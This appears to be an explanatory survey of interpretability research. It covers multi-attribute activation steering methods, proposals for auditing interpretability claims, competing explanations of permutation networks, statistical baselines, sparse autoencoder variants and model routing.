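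On Qwen3 8B, the tokens succeeded 76.9% of the time on combinations of two behaviours that the "and" token was not trained on, compared with 71.8% for written instructions and 0.5% for CAA. With three behaviours, the success rates were 59.5%, 54.0% and 0.1%. Using tokens and instructions together raised the three-behaviour rate to 62.9%. CAA mostly produced broken text, so it is easy to outperform, at least on strict requirements of this kind. Radevski and colleagues did not test K-Steering, and tone is a less strict requirement than a word count.

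MAT-STEER, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, keeps one fixed vector θ_t per attribute and varies its strength from token to token:

a′ = a + Σ_t G_t(a) θ_t

MAT-STEER computes the gate G_t(a), a number between 0 and 1, from the activation, whereas K-Steering recomputes the direction itself. Training pushes MAT-STEER's gates towards zero on tokens that need no correction, and pushes its vectors towards right angles with each other so that they interfere less. On Llama 3.1 8B, MAT-STEER raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a bias test.

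Oozeer and colleagues discussed MAT-STEER but did not test it. Ghasemi and colleagues ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of personality traits, and both scored only slightly higher than the unsteered model. The unsteered model scored 1.42 out of 10, MAT-STEER 1.51, K-Steering 1.58 and CAA 2.04. ORBIT, their own method, scored 3.08. It requires collecting examples but no training, and it rotates the part of each activation related to the chosen traits while preserving its length.

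K-Steering's creators have since studied steering along both curved and straight paths. Barez and Abdullah worked without Oozeer on *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), which moves activations along curves fitted to the data. It outperformed straight-line steering most clearly where the activations were strongly curved, but it handles only one behaviour at a time.

In October 2026, Oozeer and Abdullah returned to fixed vectors in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). Their method changes the coordinates of the activation space so that each trait has its own axis, then sets the activation to a chosen point on each axis instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. In one test, they tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic, two traits whose vectors overlap. Adding the ordinary vectors lowered the model's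 warmth score from 61.5% to 30%. Their method reduced sycophancy by the same amount but still lowered warmth to 43%, so much of the interference remained.

Ogasawara and colleagues did not compare their method with K-Steering. They tried to compare it with MAT-STEER but could not fully reproduce its data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered model scored 89% on the toxicity test, while Nguyen and colleagues reported 48% for theirs, so the gains are hard to compare.

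## Auditing interpretability research and other joint papers

K-Steering beat CAA in its creators' tests but lost to it in an outside test, so it is unclear which result to trust. In a 2026 position paper, Lan and colleagues, including Oozeer, argue that mechanistic interpretability needs a standing system for checking claims like these.

Hospitals, carmakers and banks need strong guarantees before they rely on an explanation of how a model works. Lan and colleagues argue that interpretability findings go largely unused in such settings because nobody can certify them. Some leading researchers verify their work rigorously, but the wider field has no agreed procedure for doing so. It therefore risks "interpretability illusions", explanations that look right but fail basic checks. For example, some methods find seemingly meaningful features in networks with random weights, which have learned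 nothing.

The evidence that many findings are unreliable is strong, but the claim that this is why they go unused has less support. Lan and colleagues don't cite a hospital or regulator that turned down a finding because nobody had audited it. They also find that regulations require certain outcomes, such as a specific reason for refusing a loan, but leave the method open. Low use could have other causes, including the difficulty of applying interpretability methods to very large models, which Martian counts among the field's core problems.

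### Two explanations of the same networks

Lan and colleagues' main example concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. A list of five items has 120 of them. Given two permutations, the network must predict the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the network chooses the answer c that maximises

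tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a simple one-dimensional case. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all orders with item 5 in first place. The inputs to a typical neuron cancel out when the answer belongs to its coset. With five items and five positions, 25 such tests are enough to identify any permutation. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks.

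Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, the weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only reorder, which gives each neuron both of the properties the earlier teams had noticed.

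Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning them into programs that must guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. A good explanation should greatly reduce the computation needed. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100, and they claim to understand only about half.

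All three teams used the same task and essentially the same network design, so Lan and colleagues aren't quite right that the first two papers were "incomparable due to their experimental methodology". The first two disagreed about what their evidence showed, although both had run causal tests of the kind an auditor would request. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got similar results, so passing those tests had been weak evidence for it. Poor communication doesn't explain the disagreement either, since Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions.

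Both papers might well have passed a checklist written in 2023. Reconciling them took a new theory and a new kind of test, which came 20 months after the first paper appeared. The case is therefore better evidence for continued review after publication than for fixed standards.

### Continuous review on a shared platform

Lan and colleagues first propose a website where researchers keep reviewing work after publication. It would collect meta-results, their term for useful findings too small or too negative for a paper, such as failed replications, criticisms of a single chart and half-finished experiments.

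Researchers already share such results, but in forum comments, social media threads and private messages that are hard to find later. In one LessWrong comment, a researcher applied a stricter test to a well-known explanation of a behaviour in GPT-2 small and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. On the proposed platform, that result and its code would appear beside the original claim, and others could continue the work. It would supplement peer review and not give papers an overall score.

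### Guidelines drawn from the platform

The second proposal is to turn lessons from these discussions into guidelines. A user might propose a test that anyone claiming to have found a circuit (a small part of a network that performs a task) should run. Others would argue over the evidence, and professional auditors could consult the debate. Lan and colleagues want the rules to be minimal and open to revision. They cite precedents such as MIAME, a reporting standard for gene-activity experiments, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence.

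Most of the sample guidelines are already familiar, such as comparing results with random baselines, reporting failures as well as successes, and testing steering on varied benchmarks. The K-Steering paper did the last of these only to a limited extent.

A hypothetical medical audit shows why details matter. Researchers use activation patching to find the parts of a model that flag possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main results, but notice that the study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". They recalculate using the logit difference:

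Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

Here z is a label's logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and that of "non-urgent" from 40% to 60%, while other words become less likely. "Urgent" looks better supported, but it is still half as likely as "non-urgent", so Δℓ hasn't changed. In the hypothetical audit, patching several supposedly important components has this same effect, and the auditors reject the study for clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

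### Tracking what each claim depends on

The third proposal is a tool that links each claim to the experiments, assumptions and other claims behind it. These links could be more specific than ordinary citations, pointing to a single chart instead of a whole paper. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the tool would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Researchers who disagreed about what a claim depends on could keep separate versions of the graph of links.

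Lan and colleagues suggest that language models could trace the links and that probabilistic soft logic could weigh the evidence by giving statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and connecting them with weighted rules. One rule might be that a connection is probably necessary if removing it harms performance. Lan and colleagues stress that people should treat the scores as suggestions, because the weights will often be "not objective enough, but just 'convincing enough'".

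They also built a simple auditing tool, in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and checks it against ten guidelines. Their sample explanation passed eight, but it failed to show that the circuit stayed the same across random starting points or when the search for it broke ties differently. The tool checks whether a text describes the right evidence, not whether that evidence is sound, so it could miss the fault in the medical example, where the researchers ran a causal test but measured the wrong thing.

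### Cost, incentives and reviewers

Checking other people's work takes time and computing power, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it brings little prestige. They propose public profiles that credit people for reviews, replications and small corrections, much as GitHub records contributions to software. Researchers could include these profiles in their résumés, but employers are unlikely to value them until many researchers use the platform. Lan and colleagues cite LessWrong as evidence that people will discuss research without formal rewards. They have not yet recruited users, and they suggest surveys and workshops as a next step.

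Anyone could comment, and readers could choose to see only contributions from verified experts, who might remain anonymous. The platform would verify experts by reputation and references, much as conferences choose reviewers. This would help filter out spam, but it would also bring back some of the reliance on authority that the open design is meant to avoid. Another optional filter would use a language model to judge whether an argument is logically justified, so someone would have to check that model too.

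Automation could reduce the work of tracing claims and rerunning code, though people would still have to verify the results. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing may be too expensive for the largest models. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them.

Lan and colleagues argue that even if it is enough for a method to work in practice, someone still has to define "works", for example by choosing a benchmark that resembles real use. They answer the objection that the field is too young or changes too fast for standards by saying that early drafts would expose disagreements and that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last. This is a reasonable case for starting the discussion, but regulators would need much more evidence before relying on the resulting guidelines.

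### A statistical alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes changes that a research team could make without waiting for a platform. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses to emotion because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once.

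Méloux and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could partly predict from the model's activations whether a film review was positive, although the model had learned nothing. They recommend running the same analysis on randomised versions of a network and checking whether the real one gives a clearly stronger result. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. Some of these checks need at most one extra run of the model.

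They also treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that should come with a measure of uncertainty. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed a given activation. An explanation e has an average error of

L(e) = E_q[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where D measures the difference between the two answers and E_q averages over the chosen questions. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the evidence can't decide between them, and researchers should report them all.

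This idea fits the permutation case better than the salmon analogy does. Comparing the trained network with a random one probably wouldn't have shown that the coset explanation was incomplete, because Stander and colleagues saw the coset pattern emerge during training. The teams needed questions whose answers depended on which explanation was correct. Méloux and colleagues' framework makes that need explicit, but it can't supply the questions.

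The two approaches are compatible, and Lan and colleagues already include random baselines and measures of uncertainty in their sample guidelines. The statistical approach is easier to start because authors can apply it to their own work, but it relies on them to do so. Outside audits don't necessarily need a new platform. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, includes an audit of ten interpretability papers and a public file of the evidence for each judgement. Barez, who co-wrote the auditing proposal, also co-wrote *Rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

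### Networks that are easier to analyse

An earlier paper also tried to move beyond correlational evidence. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, studied agents that learn to play games by trial and error. They replaced the usual non-linear steps in the agents' image-processing networks with bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input:

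g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so researchers can find the most influential input patterns by analysing the weights directly. This analysis is much harder with ReLUs.

The modified agents performed about as well as ordinary ones on ProcGen, a set of video games. The team also proposed a way to test whether an agent uses a concept that a classifier finds in its activations, and tried it on a maze-solving agent that tracks a piece of cheese. The main drawback is that the method can't explain existing models that lack bilinear layers.

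### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into simpler features by converting it into a long list of feature strengths, setting most of them to zero, and rebuilding the activation from the rest. A common version, TopK, keeps the K strongest features for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of K per token across a batch of text, so complicated tokens can use more.

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer and colleagues argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which rare but very strong features crowd out steadier ones. Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, scores every feature over the whole batch and makes only the top Kℓ eligible for selection. At ℓ = 1 only K features are eligible, and at the largest ℓ the method is the same as BatchTopK.

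One of their main scoring rules is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of a feature's squared strengths. They say it ranks a feature with strength 10 on half the inputs above one with strength 100 on 5% of them, but the formula gives the opposite order. Over 100 inputs, the squares add up to 5,000 for the more frequent feature and 50,000 for the rarer one, so the rule can favour the spikes it was meant to exclude. A second rule, based on the squared norm, produces the same ranking.

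The results were mixed. The team trained the autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. With the norm-based rules, two to three times as many features were active on more than 10% of tokens. In four tests of how well a few features could identify a concept, an L2 version with ℓ = 5 scored higher on two (0.743 to 0.676 and 0.851 to 0.802) and slightly lower on the others. It also left 4.7% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK.

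Sampled-SAE's features were also less consistent between training runs. Their average similarity was at most 0.18, compared with 0.28 for BatchTopK. On artificial data with known features, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variation, while Sampled-SAE did much worse because of unresolved training problems. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge finding no evidence that the denser features were easier to interpret.

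### Model routing

*Beyond Monoliths* instead aims to identify what models do well without first explaining how they work. Quirke and colleagues describe two main ways to route questions. A router can predict which model will give the best answer for its cost and call only that one, or it can call several models and have a judge choose between their answers. A cheaper version of the second method, called a cascade, tries one model at a time and stops when an answer scores high enough.

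Most of the evidence comes from earlier studies. In one, RouterBench, a cascade outperformed single models on three public benchmarks at several cost levels, but its success depended heavily on the quality of the judge. Shriyash Upadhyay of Martian co-wrote both RouterBench and *Beyond Monoliths*, so this evidence isn't fully independent of the proposal. Each of the judges that Sprejer and colleagues combined follows a different scoring guide. The guide for explanatory depth, for example, reserves the top score of 4 for answers that anticipate a reader's confusion.

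Quirke and colleagues also draw on economics, biology and political theory. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, if each member is right more often than not and their errors are independent. The errors of AI judges may not be independent. Quirke and colleagues expect many specialist models to derive from the same general ones, and such models could make the same mistakes.

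They acknowledge that routing can add delay and that a few companies could come to dominate it. They also address the objection that general models are already good enough for most uses, replying that specialists do better on high-stakes or knowledge-heavy questions. The advantage of routing therefore depends on how much better specialists remain as general models improve, and on whether the judges can detect the difference.
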